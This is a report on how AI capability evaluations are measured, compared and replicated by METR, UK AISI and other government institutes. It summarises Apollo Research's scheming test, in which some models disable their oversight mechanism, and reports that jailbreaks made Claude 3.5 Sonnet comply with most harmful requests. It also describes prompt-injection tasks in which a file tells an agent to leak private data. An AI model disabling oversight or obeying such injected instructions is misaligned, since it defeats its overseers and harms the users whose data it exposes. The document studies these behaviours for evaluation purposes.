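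Kwa defended leaving out failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. He estimated that a different kind of average would add about 25% to the times, but thought consistency mattered more than the choice of convention. This argument supports the trend well but the level only weakly. METR has argued since 2025 that the trend matters more, because even a tenfold error in the level would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about two years. The arithmetic is right if horizons double every seven months, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months.

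*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the failed attempts differently. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so the paper fits a curve to human success rates and defines an AI model's horizon as the task length up to which the model is more reliable than the human testers. Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. In a discussion under the post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the paper's author conceded that these horizons are quite sensitive to the choice of human data. Using a stronger human baseline moved the projected date for AI models to match people from early 2026 to late 2026. If Kwa is right about why testers failed, their failures are a poor basis for a trend this fast.

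### Growth curves that fit the same data

A LessWrong re-analysis from February 2026 tested whether METR's results fit steady exponential growth better than other patterns. It used item-response theory and tried four curves for the growth of ability over time: METR's exponential, two that rise faster than an exponential, and one that levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts diverged. Under the curve that levels off, models almost never reach a time horizon of one month.

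METR staff replied that its older results, going back to 2019, would fit some of these curves badly. The author added them, and the four curves still scored about the same, so the criticism stands on this point. Kwa had conceded a related point in January, that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project is highly sensitive to how far growth departs from an exponential. Changing that one setting moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050. METR has little data to choose between the values, so forecasters have to bring in other arguments. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies divide their spending on computing power, a factor METR's table does not cover.

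The same re-analysis also criticised the 80% horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for an AI model, and a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. An 80% success rate is therefore much easier to reach on tasks of average difficulty than on tasks picked at random. For one of the strongest models of late 2025, the author estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random, while METR's published figure was 42 minutes.

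METR staff answered that their curve already includes the hard and easy tasks of each length, so it is closer to the second definition, and the author withdrew the claim that METR had used the first. A statistician who works with METR had also built a model for randomly picked tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference arose because he had left out tasks with estimated times. Competent analysts working from nearly the same data disagreed by a factor of more than ten, which is a good reason to treat 80% horizons with more caution than 50% ones.

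### Few tasks between one and four hours

In 2025 the best models had horizons of between one and four hours. shash42 found 14 tasks of that length among the 170 in METR's original suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity puzzles. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can change a model's horizon noticeably.

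METR had also published a description of each task's topic. shash42 argued that a company that wanted a longer horizon could train its model on similar cybersecurity and machine learning problems, and that it might do so without METR's chart in mind, since companies want those skills anyway. Kwa accepted much of this. Companies can train on any task that a computer can grade, and he thought it would be hard for METR to build more realistic tasks than the companies' own. Outsiders cannot tell from METR's table what a company trained on.

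shash42 also suspected that the logistic formula produced the exponential trend almost by itself, because the trend reappeared when he used only each model's overall success rate and a fixed slope. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that many other curves give the same trend. Another reader explained why. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, a model that solves 80% of them has a 50% horizon of about three hours, the length that 80% of the tasks fall below. The formula hardly matters, but shash42 was right that a horizon contains little more information than a success rate. The human times supply the unit.

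### A small group of human testers

Witkin considers the human completion times the worst flaw in METR's work. METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and they made 563 attempts across all of HCAST. The 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite had 286 successful attempts, about three per task. Witkin thinks nobody can generalise from three people in one social network to software engineers at large.

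He also objects that METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so slower testers earned more. METR also paid bonuses, which counter this incentive. On a task that takes people four hours on average, a tester paid $80 an hour would get a $160 bonus for succeeding and another $320 for being the fastest. A tester with a chance of being the fastest has good reason to hurry, but one who expects to lose can still earn more by taking longer.

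Kwa acknowledges in the January note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is a rough guess at how much an unrepresentative group could matter. To measure the effect, METR would have to hire different people and time them on the private tasks.

METR has also defended its trend by pointing to similar growth on other benchmarks. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin replied that those benchmarks share many of the same faults. He said that many of their figures for how long tasks take humans are guesses, that their tasks are also unrealistic, and that companies train heavily for all of them. His point about shared errors is sound, but it gives no reason to think the errors would produce an exponential trend where there was none.

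### Benchmark tasks and work inside companies

Witkin also complained that the tasks are too tidy. When METR scored its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work difficult, no AI model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and METR found similar but noisier trends in subsets of its tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares time horizons with records of actual work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI models succeed at internal tasks of different lengths. From these success rates, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long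 for Google.

Naam, not METR, estimated the horizons on the other side of that comparison, extending METR's trend to newer models with a rule of thumb that links time horizons to Epoch AI's index of general capability. Part of the gap could therefore come from the rule. The two sets of human times are also different in kind. By one estimate Naam cites, a specialist could be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, and allowing for the full factor of ten would leave threefold and fourfold gaps, approximately. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend, which is harder to explain by a constant difference in how people measure time.

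Kwa had warned ten months earlier that people can't necessarily hand a model every task shorter than its 50% horizon. In a follow-up, METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Kwa also wrote that METR would need detailed records, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools, to learn how much AI speeds up research. Companies hold most of that evidence, and readers of Naam's comparison have to rely on what OpenAI and Google chose to publish.

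### What METR changed, and what more analysis cannot settle

METR acted fastest on the shortage of tasks, releasing Time Horizon 1.1 the month after shash42's post. Kwa's note shows that METR was already planning a larger suite, so the post may only have added urgency. Outside statisticians may have had more influence on the diagnostics in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended such checks, and they thank Jonathan Gabor, who contributed to the update, for discussions.

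Some questions, such as how long a model's 99% horizon is, need new data. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than METR's whole suite contains. If even a few tasks in each band were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's calculated horizon would be zero.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, because a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in real ability, or the reverse. Adding more tasks would not solve this problem. METR's answer is that human time gives the scale a meaning people understand. That works for a two-hour task, which one person can do alone at a computer, but the meaning is no longer clear for very long horizons, as Kwa himself points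 out. A three-year project normally involves colleagues and a manager, and METR's suite had no tasks in which the AI model exchanged messages with a person. METR's definition does not settle whether a model with a three-year horizon could do such a project with ordinary supervision, or with none.

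## The UK institute and METR: shared software, shared tasks and a test of compute limits

Outside analysts who recompute METR's figures have only METR's published results to use. UK AISI has its own tasks, staff to run them and early access to unreleased models, so it can test some of METR's claims with new evidence. But the two bodies use the same software and nearly the same statistical method, so a mistake in the software or the method would affect both bodies' results.

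### Inspect replaces Vivaria

UK AISI built Inspect for its own evaluations and released the code in May 2024. A researcher writes a task and a scoring rule, and Inspect gives the model its tools, runs the attempts, scores them and keeps a log of each one. More than 240 people have contributed to the code. A companion library, Inspect Evals, has over 200 ready-made tests. In a funding appeal on Manifund, its maintainers name UK AISI, CAISI and METR among the users.

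METR wrote its own program, Vivaria, in 2023, but Vivaria's documentation now recommends Inspect for new projects. In June 2026 UK AISI quoted a METR staff member, Mischa Spiegelmock, who called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR has built a cloud platform on Inspect and contributes to its code.

A common program makes it easier for one body to run the other's tasks, but it also removes a safeguard. While METR used Vivaria, a bug in Inspect could have shown up as a disagreement between the two bodies' results. Now it could distort both sets of results in the same way.

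METR compared the two programs when it switched, in January 2026. METR ran five models with each program on its original tasks, leaving out the task changes it made in Time Horizon 1.1. The 50% time horizons, in minutes, came out as follows:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
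| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Every Inspect figure lies within the confidence interval of the corresponding Vivaria figure. METR acknowledges that this is a weak test, because the intervals allow for variation in which tasks are drawn, and both sets of figures used the same tasks. METR therefore also compared the scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks just as large but could be due to chance.

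METR then ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new task suite with both programs. Each model's time horizon differed by at most three minutes between the programs, and the earlier gap for o3 had disappeared. METR didn't repeat this test with the strongest models it has measured, whose figures people quote most. It has only Vivaria results on the new tasks for two older models, o1-preview and an early GPT-4, because it tested them before their developer withdrew them.

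This re-run used different, independently written software. The close agreement between the results makes it unlikely that either program was scoring tasks wrongly on a large scale, but the re-run can't rule out faults introduced into Inspect later.

### What larger token budgets do to a score

Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely helped models with cyber tasks, because the models lost track or got stuck well before the budget ran out. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the security firm Irregular, reported that newer models do benefit from extra tokens. Each organisation ran its own private tasks with unusually large budgets, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Success rates kept rising at budgets 10 to 50 times the usual ones. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget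 rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Two teams found the same pattern on different tasks, which is good evidence that it holds for cyber tasks, though outsiders can't inspect either set.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the pattern holds in other fields. It measures inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task, in tokens. The researchers, mostly at UK AISI, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added earlier UK AISI results on two cyber benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, none of them from METR.

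Each model attempted each task on the five main benchmarks ten times. In five runs it received feedback after every submission on whether its answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 times. When its working text passed 130,000 tokens, it wrote a summary and continued from that. A separate language model ended the run if the answers became repetitive.

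The researchers then compared the scores at the largest budget usually found in published evaluations with the scores at their own, larger budget:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
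| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The extra tokens clearly helped on both cyber benchmarks. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested on it were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens.

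For software, the gain from a larger token budget depends on the starting budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post on this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. But many published evaluations already allow far more than 1 million tokens, and there is almost no gain when starting from the upper end of current practice. The 25% figure is therefore relevant to software evaluations with small token budgets, but it doesn't apply to every software score.

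The study also defines success generously, counting a run as successful if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model later submits a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. A programmer with a good set of tests can provide that feedback, but someone asking an open question in physics can't.

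The study uses one simple scaffold for all models, and a better one could raise the scores. Its 12 FrontierMath problems are too few to show much about the models' mathematical ability, and newer models may have been trained on them.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most later ones kept improving. A test with a small budget can therefore understate the difference between an old model and a new one. McFadyen and colleagues also found that 42 of 61 published descriptions of evaluations on these benchmarks gave no token limit.

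### Why a capped run gives a lower bound

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard task. It succeeds in 40, gives up or settles on a wrong answer in 25, and is still working in the other 35 when its tokens run out. The evaluator counts the unfinished attempts as failures and reports a success rate of 40%. With unlimited tokens, the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 75%, depending on how many of those 35 attempts would have succeeded. Statisticians call such attempts censored, because the test ended before their outcome was known.

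The size of the range depends on how many attempts the budget cut off, so a score is easier to interpret when the evaluator publishes that number. McFadyen and colleagues found that, without feedback, about a third of TerminalBench runs ended because the tokens ran out, but only 6% of FrontierMath runs did.

The bound accounts only for the effect of the budget. Other errors can still make a figure too high, and METR's checks in March 2026 suggested that this had happened with Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon.

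Long tasks run out of tokens first. In its July post, UK AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each one. These minimums rise with the time the task takes a skilled person, roughly as a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here c is a constant. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if a is 1.0, and about 1.6 times as many if a is 0.7. The post doesn't say who ran the models on METR's tasks. The 20 models tested date from March 2023 to December 2025, which fits METR's own tests, so UK AISI probably reused METR's runs. If so, the software half of the finding is a re-analysis of METR's data.

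According to a footnote to the post, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* repeated these figures, but they don't fit the exponent. If a is at most 1.0, an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the footnote's figures imply about a thousand times as many. Perhaps the footnote describes typical token use, while the exponent describes the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. The plotted data would be a better basis for a budget than these numbers.

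An exponent close to 1 is roughly what one would expect. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs: models are taking on larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, and models are using more compute relative to what a person would cost. Larger tasks alone could produce the power law, so it doesn't show that recent progress came from heavier spending.

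A fixed token budget can lower a model's measured time horizon. The Last Ones is a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for models that could complete the task with more tokens. Such failures are concentrated among the longest tasks in a suite, so the fitted curve of success rate against task length drops too early and the estimated time horizon is too short.

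Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on UK AISI's cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the budget had been the only limit, a twentyfold increase in tokens should have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold under the power law. It grew about sevenfold, so the models must also fail for other reasons.

The effect on METR's horizons is less certain. In its March post, UK AISI noted that METR's results suggest large budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks, and the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro support this. METR (2026) accepts the principle, writing in a July 2026 note on metrics that a score at a fixed level of spending is not satisfactory if the returns to spending never level off, and that it can help to report the rate of return instead. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points,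 that number can serve as the metric. If the returns follow a power law, the metric can be the elasticity, which is the change in the logarithm of the result divided by the change in the logarithm of spending. For example, an elasticity of 0.5 means that a fourfold increase in spending doubles the result.

UK AISI's cyber runs in March averaged around $10 each at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. The expense comes from repeating them across many tasks and models. A full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, takes five runs at each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens per model. They found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each, at most 20 million in all, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Short runs could give early notice that a new model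 is stronger, but they can't show how much stronger, because new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict from earlier results.

### UK AISI's revisions of its cyber doubling time

UK AISI has changed its estimate of the speed of progress in cyber more than once. Its November 2025 estimate was that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. By February 2026 it had an internal estimate of 4.7 months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, then reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. It left open whether the two models were exceptions or the start of something faster. The July post adds two more estimates, for which The Decoder gives the doubling times in days:

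| Date | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 50% and 80% horizons |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 80% horizons since late 2024, 2.5 million tokens |
| May 2026 | no new estimate | two models well above both earlier trends |
| July 2026 | 67 to 91 days | 80% horizons over the past year, 2.5 million tokens |
| July 2026 | 40 to 50 days | the same, 50 million tokens |

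These differences are large enough to matter to a government planning its defences. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and UK AISI estimates its 80% cyber horizon at 16 minutes. A year after its release, the best models would reach about 45 minutes if the horizon doubled every eight months, or about an hour and a half if it doubled every 4.7 months.

UK AISI presents the February figure as an acceleration, and new models probably account for much of the change. But the May post doesn't show how much came from newer models and how much from choosing late 2024 as the starting point, and it has no model-by-model comparison of old and new figures like the one METR published in January.

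The token limit can't explain the whole change, because the July estimate at 2.5 million tokens uses the same limit as the February one and still shows a much faster trend. Raising the limit to 50 million makes the trend about another 60% steeper.

UK AISI tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It had also improved its estimates of how long tasks take people. Its 2025 trends report relied on expert estimates alone, while the May figures use timed attempts for over a third of the tasks. The weak point is long tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and few people have attempted any of them.

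By May these tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time without the limit. UK AISI said it kept the low limit partly because, without it, success rates were so high that time horizons became "impossible to calculate". Its cyber horizon had thus become partly a measure of how efficiently a model uses tokens, which is useful for comparing models but less informative about what a well-funded attacker could do.

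Two months later, UK AISI published horizons at 50 million tokens after all, including an 80% horizon of 14 hours for the best models. Unless it had added longer tasks in the meantime, that is longer than any task in its suite. The estimate comes from a logistic fit with a penalty, a technique that METR had used with the wrong setting until March. A penalty is reasonable when a model fails too rarely to determine the shape of the curve, but the post doesn't give the penalty's strength. An increase from 2 hours is believable, since so many hard tasks needed more than 2.5 million tokens, but the 14-hour figure deserves little weight.

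### How much it helps when two estimates agree

In the May post, UK AISI supports its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber with a similar figure for software. It fitted a trend to METR's 80% time horizons for the best models from o1-preview onward and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. UK AISI treats this result as further evidence of rapid progress.

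The two figures differ in how much they can confirm, because the software figure is a re-analysis of METR's results and so contains their errors too. The choice of models and success rate also matters. METR's January figure of 89 days, or 2.9 months, was based on 50% horizons and models released since 2024.

The cyber doubling time is a partial replication, with new tasks, new runs and some new timings of people. But many of the models are the same, and the UK institute and METR both use Inspect, fit logistic curves and have few timed attempts at long tasks. The match between the two results also depends on the limit of 2.5 million tokens, since a higher limit would have shortened the cyber doubling time.

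A little arithmetic shows what shared errors do to such a comparison. Suppose two estimates each have a typical error of s, and ρ is the correlation between their errors: 0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is (s² + s² + 2ρs²)/4, and its square root is the typical error:

error of the average = s × √((1 + ρ)/2)

The typical gap between the two estimates is s × √(2(1 − ρ)). If each estimate is typically wrong by one month, the results are:

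| Correlation ρ | Error of the average | Typical gap between the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 months | 1.41 months |
| 0.5 | 0.87 months | 1.00 month |
| 0.8 | 0.95 months | 0.63 months |
| 1 | 1.00 month | 0 |

Averaging two equally precise estimates reduces the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Correlated errors also usually make the two estimates look closer together. The estimates of 4.7 and 4.2 months may therefore be close because they share a method, rather than because both are accurate.

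Nobody knows ρ, the correlation between UK AISI's errors and METR's, and it differs by kind of error. It should be low for mistakes in individual tasks, because the tasks are different. It could be high for errors caused by a fault in Inspect, or by experts generally overestimating how long big jobs take. The replication is therefore good evidence that horizons are doubling within months and not years, because sizeable errors of either kind wouldn't change that conclusion, but it can't show whether the true doubling time is four months or five.

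### Error reports and open criticism

There is little public sign that UK AISI and METR have caught each other's mistakes, although they share code and talk regularly and so could do it before anyone else. In its posts on its January and March revisions, METR credits no other evaluator with finding a mistake, and UK AISI mentions no error reported by METR in its posts on its cyber estimates. Smaller corrections to Inspect may well be recorded in its issue tracker and release notes, where most bug reports on open-source software go.

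The feedback that evaluators have described in public is about shared tools. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research, another non-government evaluator, says it told the Inspect team what it needed and where it disagreed with the design, and felt that the team took it seriously. The maintainers of Inspect Evals adjust their tests after comments from users. This feedback probably prevents errors, but none of these accounts describes one evaluator telling another that a published figure was wrong, or what happened next.

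Researchers at UK AISI have openly criticised other people's methods in a different area, the study of scheming. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) defined scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They concluded that much of the research on it was not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. The studies they discuss include one by Apollo Research, which reported that five leading models were capable of scheming.

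They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers raised the animals almost as their own children and reported the most impressive signs, such as a chimpanzee's "water bird" for a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim, who had mostly strung signs together until he got food or play. Earlier researchers had not asked what an ape with no grasp of language would have done in the same situation.

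In Apollo's test, a model receives a goal and an instruction to achieve it at all costs. It then receives information that its developers want something else, and has an opportunity to disable the mechanism that oversees it. Some models sometimes disable the mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions in such experiments to help show whether the model has a goal of its own or is following a forceful instruction. They also want fewer anecdotes, a clearer theory of what would count as scheming, and less language that attributes thoughts and desires to models without good reason. They say they want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

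One reply is that controls matter less when the aim is to find failures. If a developer claims that its model always follows certain rules, one clear violation refutes the claim, and users benefit from knowing about it however the tester provoked it. This is consistent with the criticism, which separates capability (whether a model can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to). A forceful prompt is a fair way to test capability. But the criticism is right that testers need to compare what models do under different prompts before claiming that they tend to scheme, or do so for reasons of their own.

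## Government institutes test the same models together

Government institutes have gone further than UK AISI and METR by testing the same model in the same weeks. The British and American institutes did this together first, and an international network did it later.

### The British and American tests of late 2024

In April 2024 the UK and US governments signed a memorandum agreeing to test advanced models together. That autumn the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, since renamed CAISI) and UK AISI got early access to an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then to OpenAI's o1. Their report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) came out in November, four weeks after the model's release, and their report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) came out in December.

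The headline of MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts the word "joint" in quotation marks, with some reason. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on method and on how to interpret the results. For Sonnet, they divided the work as follows:

| Field | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 public multiple-choice questions | Findings not published |
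| Cyberattacks | Cybench, 40 public tasks | 47 tasks, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | 9 public machine learning tasks | 14 families of tasks, over half adapted from METR's |
| Safeguards | Public attack methods on public questions | Public and private attack methods on public and private questions |

The agents shared a basic design, and US AISI had moved its cyber tasks onto the UK's Inspect software. But neither institute ran the other's tests, so the reports are closer to a replication than a re-run.

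The two institutes agreed most clearly on safeguards. Both used HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, but with different attack methods. UK AISI reused an unchanged attack it had developed against the previous version of Sonnet. The new version complied with 78% of the requests on a single attempt and with 98% within five. US AISI got the model to comply with most requests in every category, using variants of publicly known attacks.

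On cyberattacks the results were less consistent. Both institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts:

| Cyber tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Best earlier model | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |

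The disagreement over Sonnet is trivial. In the American test, Sonnet solved one task fewer than the best earlier model. In the British test, it solved about two more than that model at the lower level and one more at the higher level.

The American and British tests gave different results for o1. In the American test, o1 solved every task that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them did. It solved 18 tasks in total, against 14 for Sonnet. If the two models were equally good, o1 would have a one in sixteen chance of winning all four tasks on which they differed, so its lead is suggestive but not conclusive. In the British test, o1 was level with Sonnet or slightly behind it. Someone who read only the American results would have thought OpenAI had made a clear advance in hacking skill, which the British results did not show.

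The summary of the o1 report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, but the detailed results give 36%. The detailed results also list 13 tasks. Six of 13 is 46% and no whole number of them is 36%, which hints that 46% is right, but only UK AISI's records could settle it. The Sonnet report has a smaller error. Its summary gives the best earlier model 48% on the machine learning tasks, while the scores in its table average 46%. Two institutes put their names to each report, and they could have caught both errors without access to a secret model.

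The upgraded Sonnet's scores also changed between the two reports. When US AISI retested it on Cybench for the December report, its success rate per attempt rose from 26.5% to 29.8%. Its score on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% to 46%, while the number of tasks fell from 14 to 13. That 10-point rise is as large as the gap US AISI found between o1 and Sonnet.

The institutes disclosed that they had only a short time to test each model and had tuned their agents to suit Sonnet, which could have put the other models at a disadvantage. They expected users to find ways to get better performance from the models, and warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment of whether a model was safe to release. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so staff adapted the agents and ran the full set of tests again. UK AISI also disclosed that it had not attempted some software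 tasks the intended number of times and might have recorded some technical faults as model failures.

### A six-point gap and its cause

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn how to test together rather than measure how good the model was.

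One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. Singapore and the US had used the same eight examples, so the gap of more than six points was hard to explain.

According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three institutes exchanged their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and debugged the code. They found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and the institutes allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning.

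Either difference can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. Suppose the answer to a problem is 42 and the model ends with "She pays $42.00". A program that accepts only "42" will reject this. A limit on reply length can do the same to a correct solution if it cuts the model off before it states the answer.

After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score. About one question in 16 had been scored wrongly for reasons unrelated to the model's mathematics. The UK's score stayed slightly lower. The UK had apparently used different worked examples, which may explain the difference.

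The institutes also disagreed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The UK's score was 73.3 out of 100, Singapore's was 77.5 and the US's was 82.7. This time the difference came from the prompts, not from a mistake. US AISI had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two had used basic instructions. The right amount of refinement depends on whether the tester wants to know what a typical user would get or what the model can do at its best. The institutes therefore suggested reporting the range of scores across different prompts instead of choosing one score.

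The institutes could settle the GSM8K dispute because everyone had the model, the questions and the logs. A similar dispute over the tests of Sonnet and o1 would have been much harder to settle, because UK AISI's tasks were private and the models had not been released.

### The 2025 exercise on AI agents

A second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025). The third and largest exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents. Its participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

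Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. A large closed model (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B) acted as agents. Each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something innocent, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but risky, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

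Depending on the language, Model A behaved safely in 33 to 57% of tasks and Model B in 14 to 35%. English was the best language for Model A but not for Model B. Each model attempted each task only once per language, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

#### Translation and broken tools

To translate a test for agents, the institutes also had to translate parts of the simulated software that the agents use. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looks the person up, the tool fails. This can lower the safety score, because an agent that can't finish an innocent task fails the test, or raise it, because an agent that can't carry out a hidden malicious instruction may pass.

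The Canadian team saw the second effect in Farsi. Model B's score for protecting sensitive information was eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The team examined the attempts and found that the agents were worse at using the tools in Farsi, not more careful. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it.

#### Automatic graders and human reviewers

Two other models, C and D, and people who knew the language graded the full record of each attempt. On average, Model C's grades differed from the human grades in about 23% of cases and Model D's in about 28%. In most languages, the models graded more leniently than the people did. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the model graders classified the request as harmless. In another, a model grader recorded an outright refusal even though it also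 wrote that the agent had started on a harmful task.

The effect on a published score depends on which way the mistakes go. Suppose human reviewers pass 46 attempts out of 100 and an automatic grader disagrees on 23:

| Direction of the 23 disagreements | Pass rate from the automatic grader |
|---|---|
| All too lenient | 69% |
| 15 too lenient, 8 too strict | 53% |
| All too strict | 23% |

If the grader's mistakes were split evenly between false passes and false fails, the pass rate would barely change, even though nearly a quarter of the verdicts would be wrong. An evaluator using an automatic grader therefore needs people to check a sample for both the number and the direction of its errors. South Korea's team ran into this problem when it compared models of different sizes using only the automatic graders. One large model did worse on fraud than a smaller model from the same family,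 and the team could not tell whether the model or the grader was responsible.

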